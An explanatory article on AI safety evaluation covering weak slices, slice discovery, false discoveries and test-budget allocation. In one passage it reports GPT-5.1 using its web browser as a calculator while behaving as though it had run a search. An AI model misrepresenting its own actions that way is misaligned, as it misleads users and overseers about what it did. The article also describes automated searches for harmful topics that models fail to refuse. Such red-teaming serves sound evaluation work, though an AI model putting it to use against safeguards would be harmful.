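# Oversampling weak slices in AI safety evaluation, and the risk when developers choose the slices

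## What slices are and why evaluators test some of them more heavily

Developers and auditors check the safety of an AI model by sending it a set of inputs, called test cases, and comparing each response with a written standard of what the model should and should not do. An evaluator who oversamples weak slices concentrates the test on the kinds of input, or slices, where the model fails most, instead of copying the mix that real users send. The evaluator may be the model's developer, an outside auditor or a public body. Someone has to write or collect every case and grade every response, so the number of cases is limited, and using more of them for one kind of input leaves fewer for the others.

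A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as a topic, a language or a user group. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, gives the example of a program that detects cars in photographs well in general but may do poorly on vintage cars. For a chat assistant, questions about medicines form a slice, and so do messages in Welsh. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the model's response breaks the safety standard, and an evaluator can compute it for all inputs or for a single slice. A slice's traffic share is the proportion of real use that falls in it. If a set of slices covers all inputs without overlapping, the overall failure rate is the sum of each slice's failure rate multiplied by its traffic share.

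Suppose an assistant's traffic falls into three slices. Slice A contains ordinary requests, slice B contains requests for medical advice, and slice C contains conversations about self-harm in a language the assistant rarely supports.

| Slice | Traffic share | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 requests | Cases in a representative test of 1,000 | Failures to expect in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
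| A: ordinary requests | 94% | 0.1% | 94 | 940 | 0.94 |
| B: medical advice | 5% | 2% | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| C: self-harm, rarely supported language | 1% | 20% | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 100% | 0.394% | 394 | 1,000 | 3.94 |

The overall failure rate is (0.94 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 2%) + (0.01 × 20%) = 0.394%. Slice C makes up 1% of requests but accounts for about half of all failures.

### How an average hides a weak slice

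An assistant that failed on 0.394% of requests in every slice would have the same overall failure rate as the one in the table. But it would fail people in slice C on about one in 250 requests, while the assistant in the table fails them on one in five.

Eyuboglu and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained a model to detect neckties in photographs of celebrities, selecting the training pictures so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together. On pictures without a necktie, the model was right 99.1% of the time overall, but only 51.9% when the person wore eyeglasses. Because they built the weakness in, the experiment shows only that a high average can coexist with near-random performance on a slice. A less artificial example comes from medicine. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Oakden-Rayner and colleagues with the term "hidden stratification"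 for the problem of models that score well on average but consistently fail a clinically important minority, such as patients with a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer.

Safety tests of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, show the same pattern. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average of 73.2% safe responses across 20 models and ten domains. Twelve models scored 100% in at least one domain. Yet the six best models, which all averaged above 83%, each responded safely less than half the time in the domain of privacy and impersonation.

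Those models are now old, but newer ones are uneven too. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent models on prompts covering 84 safety labels and found that each had its own weak spots. The models were generally less safe in Chinese than in English, and less safe in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges. The researchers used roughly equal numbers of Chinese and English prompts and ran the models without the filters that a deployed product might have, so the differences between slices are more useful than the averages, which describe the test set and not any population of users.

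### Why a representative test of a safe model contains few failures

A representative set is a set of test cases whose mix matches real use. It is the obvious choice for predicting how a model will behave after release, and it doesn't require a theory of where the model is weak. Its drawback, as the table shows, is that a representative test of 1,000 cases includes only 10 from slice C and yields about four failures in total.

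Ten cases are too few to measure slice C. If the true failure rate is 20%, the assistant has an 11% chance of passing all ten and a 12% chance of failing four or more. Two careful evaluators could run the same test on the same assistant, and one could find no failures while the other finds a 40% failure rate. Four failures also give a developer little evidence about whether the assistant misread the language, missed the signs of distress, or recognised both and still responded badly.

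Real models fail less often than the imaginary model, which makes the shortage worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses. At that rate, an evaluator would have to grade about 27,000 representative responses to expect one such failure.

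A sample large enough to produce one failure on average may still contain none, so evaluators need a larger sample to be fairly sure of seeing one. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once only if it occurs about three times in 100,000 or more often. By the same calculation, evaluators would need roughly 81,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of GPT-5.4's self-harm failures.

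Even a developer with a very large supply of conversations runs into this limit. OpenAI's deployment simulation method takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next response. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's lower limit in OpenAI's experiments was behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

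Sometimes the slice itself is rare, not just the failures in it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 2,000 messages would contain one such message on average. OpenAI gives this rarity as its reason for supplementing measurements of real use with tests built from deliberately difficult conversations. The company was still reporting results on challenging self-harm cases in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

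A small share of traffic can still involve many people. If the imaginary assistant handled a million requests a day, it would fail 2,000 times a day in slice C.

### Oversampling and its origin in surveys

The remedy comes from survey research, where pollsters have long had to report on groups that contribute few respondents to an ordinary sample. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a June 2016 survey that focused on Hispanic Americans, who made up about 15% of the population. Pew's previous survey, in March, had reached 291 Hispanic respondents out of 2,254, or 13%. In June, Pew gave Hispanic people a higher chance of selection and reached 543 out of 2,245, or 24%. That made the estimates for Hispanic respondents more precise, but it would have distorted any figure for the whole country.

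Pew corrected the distortion by weighting, which makes some answers count for more than others. On these figures alone, each Hispanic respondent would count as about 0.6 of a person (15 divided by 24) and everyone else as about 1.1. *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, 2015−2018* (Chen, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes a weight as the number of people in the population that one participant represents.

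Safety evaluators can likewise oversample a slice, which means giving it a larger share of the test cases than its share of real use. Suppose the evaluator of the imaginary assistant divides the 1,000 cases into 400 from slice A, 300 from B and 300 from C. The test should now produce about 66 failures instead of four, 60 of them from slice C. If the evaluator repeated the test many times, the measured failure rate for slice C would be between about 15% and 25% in 19 tests out of 20.

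This test's raw failure rate is 6.6%, about 17 times the assistant's true overall failure rate in use. Weighting each slice's result by its share of traffic brings the expected figure back to 0.394%.

The drawback is that each case from slice A now counts for more than twice its share of the test, so a single chance failure among the 400 adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the overall estimate. Evaluators manage this tradeoff through their choice of allocation, the rule that divides a fixed number of cases among the slices.

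Oversampling in safety evaluation differs from oversampling in surveys in two ways. Pew oversampled Hispanic people because they were a small group of interest, whereas a safety evaluator often picks a slice because the model is already known to fail there. Pollsters can also look up a group's share of the population in official statistics, but there are no official statistics on what people type into a chat assistant.

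### Three questions a test may answer

People who commission a safety test may want to know how often the model fails in use, how badly it does in its worst slice, or whether it has a weak slice that nobody has noticed. A result that answers one of these questions well can be useless for answering another.

How often a model fails in use depends on how often users send each kind of prompt. A representative test set estimates this failure rate directly, while an oversampled set requires weighting each slice's result by its share of real queries. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the weights matter. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, about twice the rate. Multiplying each rate by how common the topic is in a public collection of chats gives estimates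 of about 1 self-harm failure and 7 hateful or toxic failures per 100,000 queries.

Without sampling weights, a test concentrated on failures doesn't show how probable those failures are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Sampling from a fixed mix of prompts preserves information about frequency but produces too few rare events to measure. Searching for severe failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is.

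Eshra and colleagues also offer a way to get some of both. Their method steers the test towards more and more extreme responses in stages and records what fraction of cases passes each stage. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, the most extreme behaviour has a probability of one in a thousand, but the evaluator never has to look for anything rarer than one in ten at any stage. They applied this to overlong and repetitive responses, using artificially generated prompts, and they caution that the probabilities are not estimates for real deployment. For rare risks in real traffic, Williams and colleagues suggest a related approach, skewing the sample towards likely failures and then correcting for the skew.

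The worst slice's failure rate doesn't depend on its share of traffic. For the imaginary assistant, the worst slice is C, with a failure rate of 20%, and that rate would be the same if C were a tenth of the size. The overall rate is a poor guide here. Eliminating every failure in slice A would lower the overall rate to 0.300%, and halving the failure rate in slice C would lower it to 0.294%, but only the second change would help anyone in slice C. Failure rates also count every failure equally, although unsafe advice to a suicidal person is plainly worse than most breaches of a content rule. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks (standard public tests) that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished between levels of severity.

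The hardest of the three questions to settle is whether an unknown weak slice exists. Suppose slice A includes questions about mixing household chemicals, which make up 0.05% of all traffic, and the assistant fails on half of them. Those failures would account for about a quarter of the failures in slice A, and the slice's average failure rate would still be 0.1%. A representative test of 1,000 cases would include an average of 0.5 such questions. The oversampled test would include about 0.2, because it moved cases out of slice A. Oversampling known weak slices therefore makes an unknown one somewhat harder to find.

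Existing tests do little to close the gap. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as covering risks researchers had already identified, and only two as covering risks nobody had foreseen.

Representative sets are better at catching failures that nobody thought to test for, provided those failures are common enough to turn up. Williams and colleagues describe one in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. No existing test targeted this behaviour, but an automated audit picked it up when they later replayed ordinary conversations through the model. They conclude that the same audit would have caught it before release. This is a single example of a fairly frequent failure, so it is weak evidence about the chances of catching a rare one.

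### Who is in a position to choose the slices

Someone has to decide which conversations form a slice, such as self-harm conversations in a particular language, whether to test it with 300 cases instead of 10, and how much weight to give its results. Usage data is the best basis for all three decisions, and developers hold most of it. Sheahan and Carroll, who work on this problem at OpenAI, write that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations, because the conversations are private and developers usually cannot share them.

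Public data is a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of a million volunteered conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict failure rates in OpenAI's traffic. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used the company's own recent data. Access to private data has also begun to widen a little. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes a pilot in which three outside research groups ran studies of their own design on roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups saw aggregated categories rather than the conversations themselves. They studied how people work with the model, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, but not where it fails. For now, outside evaluators often depend on the developer whose model they are testing to learn that slice C exists or to give it the correct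 weight.

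## Finding the slices where a model does worst

An evaluator has to know that a weak slice exists before oversampling it. Some slices come from a list written before the test, which leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. Others come from slice discovery, which searches a model's results for slices where the model does badly. This search can also miss weak slices, and it can report slices that aren't weak.

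### Fixed lists and expert suggestions

In the simplest approach, the evaluator lists harm categories or user groups before seeing any results, assigns each test case to one, and calculates each category's failure rate. Chance patterns in the results therefore can't influence the list, and anyone can use it to compare two models category by category.

Detailed lists require many test cases, however. *Beyond Binary Labels* used 84 safety labels. Splitting each label by two languages, and by single exchanges or multi-turn conversations, gives 336 slices, and 30 cases for each would come to 10,080. An evaluator who reports only the 84 labels avoids most of those cases but averages over the combinations. In the imaginary assistant, slice C is one of these combinations, and neither self-harm nor the rarely supported language would identify it alone.

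Benchmark categories may also not match how models fail. *FailureScope* (2026) grouped 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models failed them, and most of the 25 clusters mixed tasks from different benchmarks. The clusters were loosely separated, with a silhouette score of 0.12 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups, so the result is better evidence against relying on benchmark categories than for using these clusters instead.

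Experts can suggest slices that no standard list contains. A clinician, for example, might know the slang that teenagers use for self-harm. But *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) points out that practitioners often don't know all the important weak slices, even after spending a long time with the data.

The evaluator also has to find cases that fit an expert's suggestion before testing it, and this step has limited what people test. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing evaluation results. Almost all the slices in those projects relied on existing labels or on properties that a short program can compute, such as text length.

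SemSlicer lets a user describe a slice in a word or phrase, then uses a language model to classify which cases belong to it. In one example, a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags comments related to Muslims. A search for the words "muslim" and "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but the language model finds some of these. Whether a comment about Turkey's ruling party belongs in that slice is debatable, so the slice is partly defined by how the language model classifies such cases.

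### Searching labelled attributes

Slice Finder, built by Chung and colleagues, searches for weak slices without anyone having to suggest them. It takes the model under test and a table of test cases with labelled attributes and correct answers. It first compares the model's errors on each slice defined by a single attribute, such as "married", with its errors on all the other cases. A slice is flagged if the gap in average error is large relative to the normal spread of errors and is unlikely to be due to chance, according to a significance test. The system then narrows the slices it didn't flag by adding a second attribute, then a third, and so on. The output is a short list of weak slices, with the simplest descriptions first and larger slices ahead of smaller ones.

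The researchers tried it on a model that used 30,000 census records to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The largest weak slice was married people, with 14,065 records. That slice is easy to understand and act on, but only because the census records marital status. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that such searches work only if someone has specified the right categories and the data contain them. A chat log may record the date and the language, but it won't have a column for hints of suicidal intent.

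### Clustering errors

Later systems tried to do without labelled attributes. Domino, a system for images and medical recordings, was among the best known. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define an underperforming slice formally. Let *h* be the model, *X* an input and *Y* the correct answer. Let ℓ be a performance score for which higher is better, and let *S* equal 1 for inputs in the slice and 0 for all others. The model underperforms on the slice if

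E[ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 1] < E[ℓ(*h*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 0] − ε

This means the average score inside the slice is more than ε below the average score outside it. The researchers measured accuracy and set ε at ten percentage points.

The margin matters a great deal in safety testing. With a ten-point margin, slice C easily qualifies as underperforming, because the imaginary assistant fails on 20% of requests in that slice and about 0.2% of all other requests. Slice B, medical advice, has a failure rate of 2% against about 0.3% elsewhere, so it doesn't qualify, even though it produces a quarter of all the assistant's failures. The definition is also relative, so a model that is equally unsafe everywhere has no underperforming slices.

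Domino takes a set of inputs, the correct answers and the model's predictions, and works in three steps:

1. It converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs have similar numbers. Text descriptions get embeddings in the same space.
2. It groups inputs that are close together and on which the model makes similar mistakes.
3. It looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches each group, and offers that phrase as a description.

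To test Domino, the researchers created 1,235 settings, each containing a slice of photographs, chest X-rays or brain recordings on which a model was known to do poorly. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed nearly two-thirds. It gave the slice's exact name in 35% of settings.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports more accurate results than Domino and two other methods on a public benchmark of 886 settings. Domino's descriptions come from a separate image-and-text model, so they may describe what the pictures in a slice have in common without explaining why the model under test gets them wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by analysing models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then use those concepts to reach an answer. It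 changes the concept predictions one at a time to see which affect the answer, then groups the errors by those concepts. The explanation is therefore based on the model's own calculation, but the method works only for models built this way, which ordinary chat assistants are not.

### Do discovered slices lead people to the right conclusion?

A cluster of errors is useful to an evaluator only if somebody can say what the cases have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They recruited 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning and showed them groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object. Some groups came from Domino, some came from PlaneSpot, another clustering method, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors, included for comparison.

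Each student wrote 12 hypotheses about where the model did badly, 180 in total. The researchers then looked for photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the model had got them wrong. They found enough to check 136 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

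| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 shown |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. More than a third of the hypotheses based on random errors were also correct, so Domino doesn't account for the full 73%.

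The most useful finding for evaluators is that students' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the group looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Students also often disagreed about what a group showed. Three students saw each Domino and PlaneSpot group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, while all three disagreed for 30%. This was a small study of photographs, and people may find it easier or harder to describe groups of conversations.

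Active slice discovery involves a person earlier, while the algorithm is still working out which cases belong to the slice. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, start with a set of test results, a few cases that a person has already marked as inside or outside a slice, and a limit on how many more the person can be asked to mark. The algorithm picks a case, usually one it classifies with low confidence, and the person marks whether it belongs. The algorithm then updates its rule and picks another case. The final rule predicts which of the remaining cases belong to the slice.

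The researchers simulated this with online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. They report that the method reached competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the available labels. The largest reduction in labels was on one slice, comments marked with the reaction "disagree", where a classifier that needed careful tuning reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels instead of 12,504.

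With a simpler classifier, they compared four slices. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians, but results for the reactions "disagree" and "sad" barely improved with fewer than 1,000. People had defined all of these slices beforehand, so the experiments show how many labels an evaluator might need to sort cases into a known slice but offer little evidence about finding an unknown one.

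### Language models that propose topics

These searches all use existing cases. A language model can instead propose topics and write new cases. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to find harmful requests that other models would fail to refuse. In each round, GPT-4 proposed ten topics and the researchers removed any that weren't harmful. GPT-4 then wrote ten prompts for each remaining topic, and the system recorded how often the tested model refused. GPT-4 received those results before proposing the next ten topics. After ten rounds, the system selected the topic with the most failures and generated a new, larger set of prompts about it.

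Models responded unsafely to 38% of AutoBencher's prompts on average, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two existing safety tests. Human reviewers judged 98.4% of the AutoBencher prompts harmful. One weak topic was requests to reproduce past disasters and attacks, worded as questions about history, and every model family except Claude 3 failed on it.

The 38% figure isn't an estimate of how often those models failed in use, because the system was searching for topics that produce failures. XSTest also sets a low bar for comparison, since it was designed to catch models that refuse too much. The list of topics is the useful result, though it describes models that developers have since replaced.

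Recent systems control the search more carefully. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between a broad search for new topics and a narrow search that varies a question the model has already got wrong. It favours questions whose variations have often produced failures, but gives a bonus to questions it has rarely explored, so that it doesn't focus the whole search on one weakness. It then clusters the failures by the question's subject and the type of error. To describe a cluster, it compares failures at the cluster's edge with similar questions that the model answered correctly, which helps show where the weakness ends.

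ProbeLLM uses only questions with checkable answers, which rules out many safety questions, such as whether a reply to a distressed person was adequate. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) has a similar restriction, since it tested assistants that answer questions about meetings and checked their answers against transcripts. A search that learned from earlier results found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing.

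### Why searches flag slices that aren't weak

Searching many slices produces false discoveries, slices that look weak but aren't. A significance test at the 5% level will wrongly flag a sound slice about one time in 20, so a search of 100 sound slices will flag about five by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With only eight slices, it is still 34%, as Chung and colleagues calculate.

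Small slices are the most likely to mislead. Suppose an assistant fails on exactly 5% of requests of every kind, and an evaluator divides 1,000 test cases into 100 slices of ten. About nine of those slices will contain two or more failures, a measured failure rate of at least 20%. In a slice of 200 cases, a measured rate that high would be practically impossible. In a comparison on census data that left out the significance test, one version of Slice Finder listed a slice of five records among its top results, with an effect nearly twice as large as the one for married people.

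The measured failure rate of a slice found by a search is also usually higher than its true rate, even when the slice really is weak. The search picks slices with high measured rates, and those rates are often high partly by chance.

Clustering can exaggerate a model's weakness by grouping its errors and leaving out similar cases that it got right. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the 10% the model got wrong could convince a user that it always fails on such pictures.

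Bad grading can also create a false slice. For one class of attacks on AI agents, *FailureScope* compared the success rate according to an AI judge with the rate according to records of what the agents executed. The two rates differed by 73 to 100 percentage points. Anyone who relied on that judge to search for the agents' weak slice would have found the judge's instead.

### Confirming a slice on fresh cases

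To correct for chance and selection, the evaluator can write down the description of the slice, collect new cases that fit it and measure the failure rate again. In the example with 100 slices, the evaluator could draw 100 new cases for each of the nine suspicious slices. A sound slice should produce about five failures. If the evaluator calls a slice weak only when it produces at least 12, a sound slice will be called weak only about 0.4% of the time, while a slice with a true failure rate of 20% will be called weak about 99% of the time. This check requires 900 more cases, and it would still miss a slice with a true rate of 8% about nine times in ten.

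Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show in *Measurement Under Selection* how much difference confirmation can make. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions from a long-document benchmark, and it got 51% wrong. SliceLine, a tool that searches labelled attributes, found groups of questions with error rates of 85% to 93%, high enough that most evaluators would be tempted to report a weakness.

The researchers' procedure checks each pattern twice. It first shuffles the labels that assign questions to slices, creating decoys that show how large a gap can arise by chance. A pattern that stands out from the decoys must then show a gap of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on questions held back from the search. In one analysis, 20 of 34 candidate patterns initially had gaps of at least ten points. Only one stood out from the decoys, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 5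 on the held-back questions.

The procedure did confirm a weakness that the researchers had built into a separate test. In that test, the model got 65% of questions wrong when it had to look up three linked facts, and 7.5% when it had to look up only one.

A slice can be weak even when a test fails to confirm it. In simulations with samples of this size, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a true gap of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to reach 36 to 47 points, depending on the test, for them to confirm it in about 80% of simulations. Many important safety failures would produce much smaller gaps. An evaluator who suspects that a slice is weak therefore needs to oversample it just to find out.

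Held-back cases don't remove every false alarm either. When the researchers simulated the long-document test with no real patterns in it, their procedure still reported at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs, down from 23% before the final check. Combining the same check with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, reduced this to 1.4%.

Fresh cases can confirm that a slice is weak only if they were kept out of the search. Rewording a prompt that already failed doesn't provide independent evidence about the whole slice, and an evaluator who changes a slice's description after seeing the new results needs another set of cases. Some statistical tests stay valid while an evaluator is still choosing slices, but a simple check on held-back data does not.

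### What a search can't find

A search of existing results can find only slices that those results contain. Questions about mixing household chemicals, the imaginary assistant's unnoticed weak slice, are so rare that even a representative pool of 20,000 cases would contain only about ten. The assistant would fail five of these, out of roughly 79 failures in the whole pool. A clustering method would have to group those five failures together, and an evaluator would have to take the group seriously even though small groups produce many false alarms.

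Real failures can be just as scattered. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) analysed about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents. At most 1,033 of the sessions contained a failure, and automated grouping sorted the failures into 538 categories, an average of fewer than two sessions per category. They developed a way to put an upper limit on the probability that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. That can help a developer decide when to stop testing, but it doesn't identify the failures that testing hasn't found.

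Systems that write their own cases can go beyond an existing pool, but their coverage depends on what the language model proposes. In early trials of AutoBencher, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues noticed that the model tended to propose well-known topics, so they gave it feedback from earlier rounds. Their safety search also used categories from existing datasets to define harmful topics, so it had some of the same gaps as a fixed list.

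Other clusters don't correspond to anything a person would name. Konforti and colleagues note that some slices these methods find reflect noise rather than a systematic weakness. An evaluator who can't describe a slice can't collect new cases to confirm it, estimate its share of traffic or oversample it in the next test.

When several descriptions fit the same group of examples, the evaluator has to choose one. In Johnson and colleagues' study, all three students who saw one group of photographs concluded that the model struggled with broccoli on pizza. Testing broccoli in cooked dishes would have been just as reasonable and would probably have given a different failure rate. An evaluator with an interest in the result could deliberately choose the description that gives the rate they prefer.

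## Dividing the test budget among slices

An evaluator who knows which slices are weak still has to decide how many test cases to take from each slice. The allocation determines how precisely the test measures the overall failure rate and the failure rate within each slice, and an allocation that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

### The weighted estimate and its error

To recover the overall failure rate from an oversampled test, the evaluator weights each slice's result by its traffic share. If *W*ₕ is the traffic share of slice *h* and *p̂*ₕ is the failure rate measured there, the estimate is

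*p̂* = Σ *W*ₕ *p̂*ₕ

As long as the cases from each slice are a random sample of it, this estimate is right on average under any allocation that gives every slice at least one case. The allocation affects how far a single test is likely to stray from that average. The variance of the estimate is

Var(*p̂*) = Σ *W*ₕ² *S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ

Here *n*ₕ is the number of cases from slice *h*, and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of the results within that slice. If every result is a pass or a fail, *S*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), where *p*ₕ is the slice's true failure rate. *S*ₕ is zero when the model always passes or always fails, and peaks at 0.5 when the model fails half the time. The square root of the estimate's variance is its standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

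A slice therefore adds a lot of uncertainty if it carries a lot of traffic, if its results vary, or if the test includes few cases from it.

The formula treats the traffic shares as exact. If slice C of the imaginary assistant actually made up 2% of traffic, with slice A's share smaller by the same amount, the true overall failure rate would be 0.593% instead of 0.394%. An evaluator who used the wrong shares would still estimate about 0.394%, no matter how many cases the test contained.

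### Neyman allocation

The allocation with the smallest variance takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. It gives each slice a number of cases in proportion to its traffic share multiplied by its standard deviation:

*n*ₕ ∝ *W*ₕ *S*ₕ

A slice needs more test cases if it has a larger share of traffic, because an error in its estimate has a larger effect on the overall rate. It also needs more if its results have a larger standard deviation, because a few varied results are a poor guide to the rest of the slice.

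The rule also follows from adding cases one at a time. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman* that one more case from slice *h* reduces the variance by *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ² / [*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)], and that always adding the case that reduces it most gives the best overall allocation. In a representative test of the imaginary assistant, with 940 cases from slice A, 50 from B and 10 from C, an extra case from C would reduce the variance about 146 times as much as an extra case from A. This advantage shrinks as C receives more cases, until an extra case from any slice would reduce the variance by about the same amount.

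The standard deviations in the three slices are 0.032, 0.14 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the traffic shares gives 0.0297, 0.0070 and 0.0040, so Neyman allocation assigns about 730 cases to A, 172 to B and 98 to C. Slice C fails 200 times as often as slice A, but relative to its share of traffic it is sampled only about 13 times as heavily. At low failure rates, the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the failure rate, so the rule oversamples weak slices less than their failure rates might suggest.

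The cost per case can also differ between slices. Grading a conversation about self-harm in a rarely supported language, for example, might require a clinician who speaks that language. Morikawa and colleagues divide each slice's allocation by the square root of its cost per case, so if cases from slice C cost four times as much as the others, C's allocation would halve relative to the other slices.

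### Four ways to divide 1,000 cases

The table compares four allocations for the imaginary assistant. Standard errors are in percentage points, and the last column gives the failure rate that an evaluator would report without weighting.

| Allocation | Cases from A / B / C | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, slice C | Expected unweighted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to traffic | 940 / 50 / 10 | 0.19 | 12.6 | 0.4% |
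| Neyman | 730 / 172 / 98 | 0.13 | 4.0 | 2.4% |
| Equal | 333 / 333 / 334 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 7.4% |
| Worst-first | 50 / 100 / 850 | 0.43 | 1.4 | 17.2% |

Neyman allocation gives the best estimate of the overall rate. A proportional test would need more than 2,100 cases to match it. Equal allocation is also more precise than the proportional test for both the overall rate and slice C. So is the earlier split of 400, 300 and 300 cases, which has standard errors of 0.16 points for the overall rate and 2.3 points for slice C. Moderate oversampling can therefore improve both estimates. It does so in this example because the proportional test uses so many cases on requests that almost always pass.

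The worst-first test oversamples too heavily to give a useful estimate of the overall rate, because its standard error is larger than the rate itself. About 19 times in 20, the 50 cases from slice A would contain no failures, and the weighted estimate would be near 0.3%. The rest of the time, a single failure in slice A would add 1.9 points and push the estimate above 2%. The unweighted result would be 17.2%, about 44 times the true rate.

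But the worst-first test is the best of the four for a developer trying to fix slice C. Suppose a new version lowers the slice's failure rate from 20% to 15%. With the worst-first test's 850 cases for each version, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so the improvement would probably be clear. With the 98 cases from Neyman allocation, the standard error is 5.4 points, and the developer couldn't distinguish the improvement from chance.

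Sometimes the purpose of a test is to make a decision rather than a measurement. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) considers a developer who wants to know whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. An AI judge assesses both versions' answers to every prompt. People then check prompts one at a time and stop once the evidence is conclusive.

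Under Neyman allocation, people mainly check prompts on which the judge is unsure. But a confident judge can be wrong, and a mistake on a prompt that people rarely check requires a very large correction. To limit the risk of a wrong decision, the test has to allow for such a correction from the start, so evidence builds up slowly even if the judge never makes that mistake. In the researchers' experiments, Neyman allocation used more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time. Their own method checks each prompt at least in proportion to how far the true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction, and it needed fewer labels than the alternatives.

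### Learning the allocation during the test

Neyman allocation requires each slice's standard deviation, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing. The evaluator can estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot and allocate the remaining cases accordingly, but the resulting allocation can be very poor when failures are rare.

Suppose the evaluator of the imaginary assistant starts with ten cases from each slice. About 72% of the time, the only failures will be in slice C. The estimated standard deviations for A and B are then zero, so the rule assigns all 970 remaining cases to C. The final estimate will be about 0.2%, half the true rate. Its calculated standard error will be about 0.01 percentage points, although the estimate is off by about 0.2 points.

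TS-Neyman, the method of Morikawa and colleagues, avoids this by taking account of how little a small sample reveals. It uses Thompson sampling, a technique for choosing between options while still learning about them:

1. The evaluator grades a few cases from each slice, at least two.
2. For each slice, the algorithm works out which standard deviations are plausible given the results so far, and draws one at random. The range is wide for a slice with few cases and narrow for a slice with many.
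3. It calculates how much one more case from each slice would reduce the variance if the values it drew were correct.
4. The evaluator grades a case from the slice with the largest reduction, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

The algorithm will sometimes draw a high value for a slice with no failures among its first few cases, so it tests that slice again. As results accumulate, the draws settle near the true values and the allocation approaches Neyman's.

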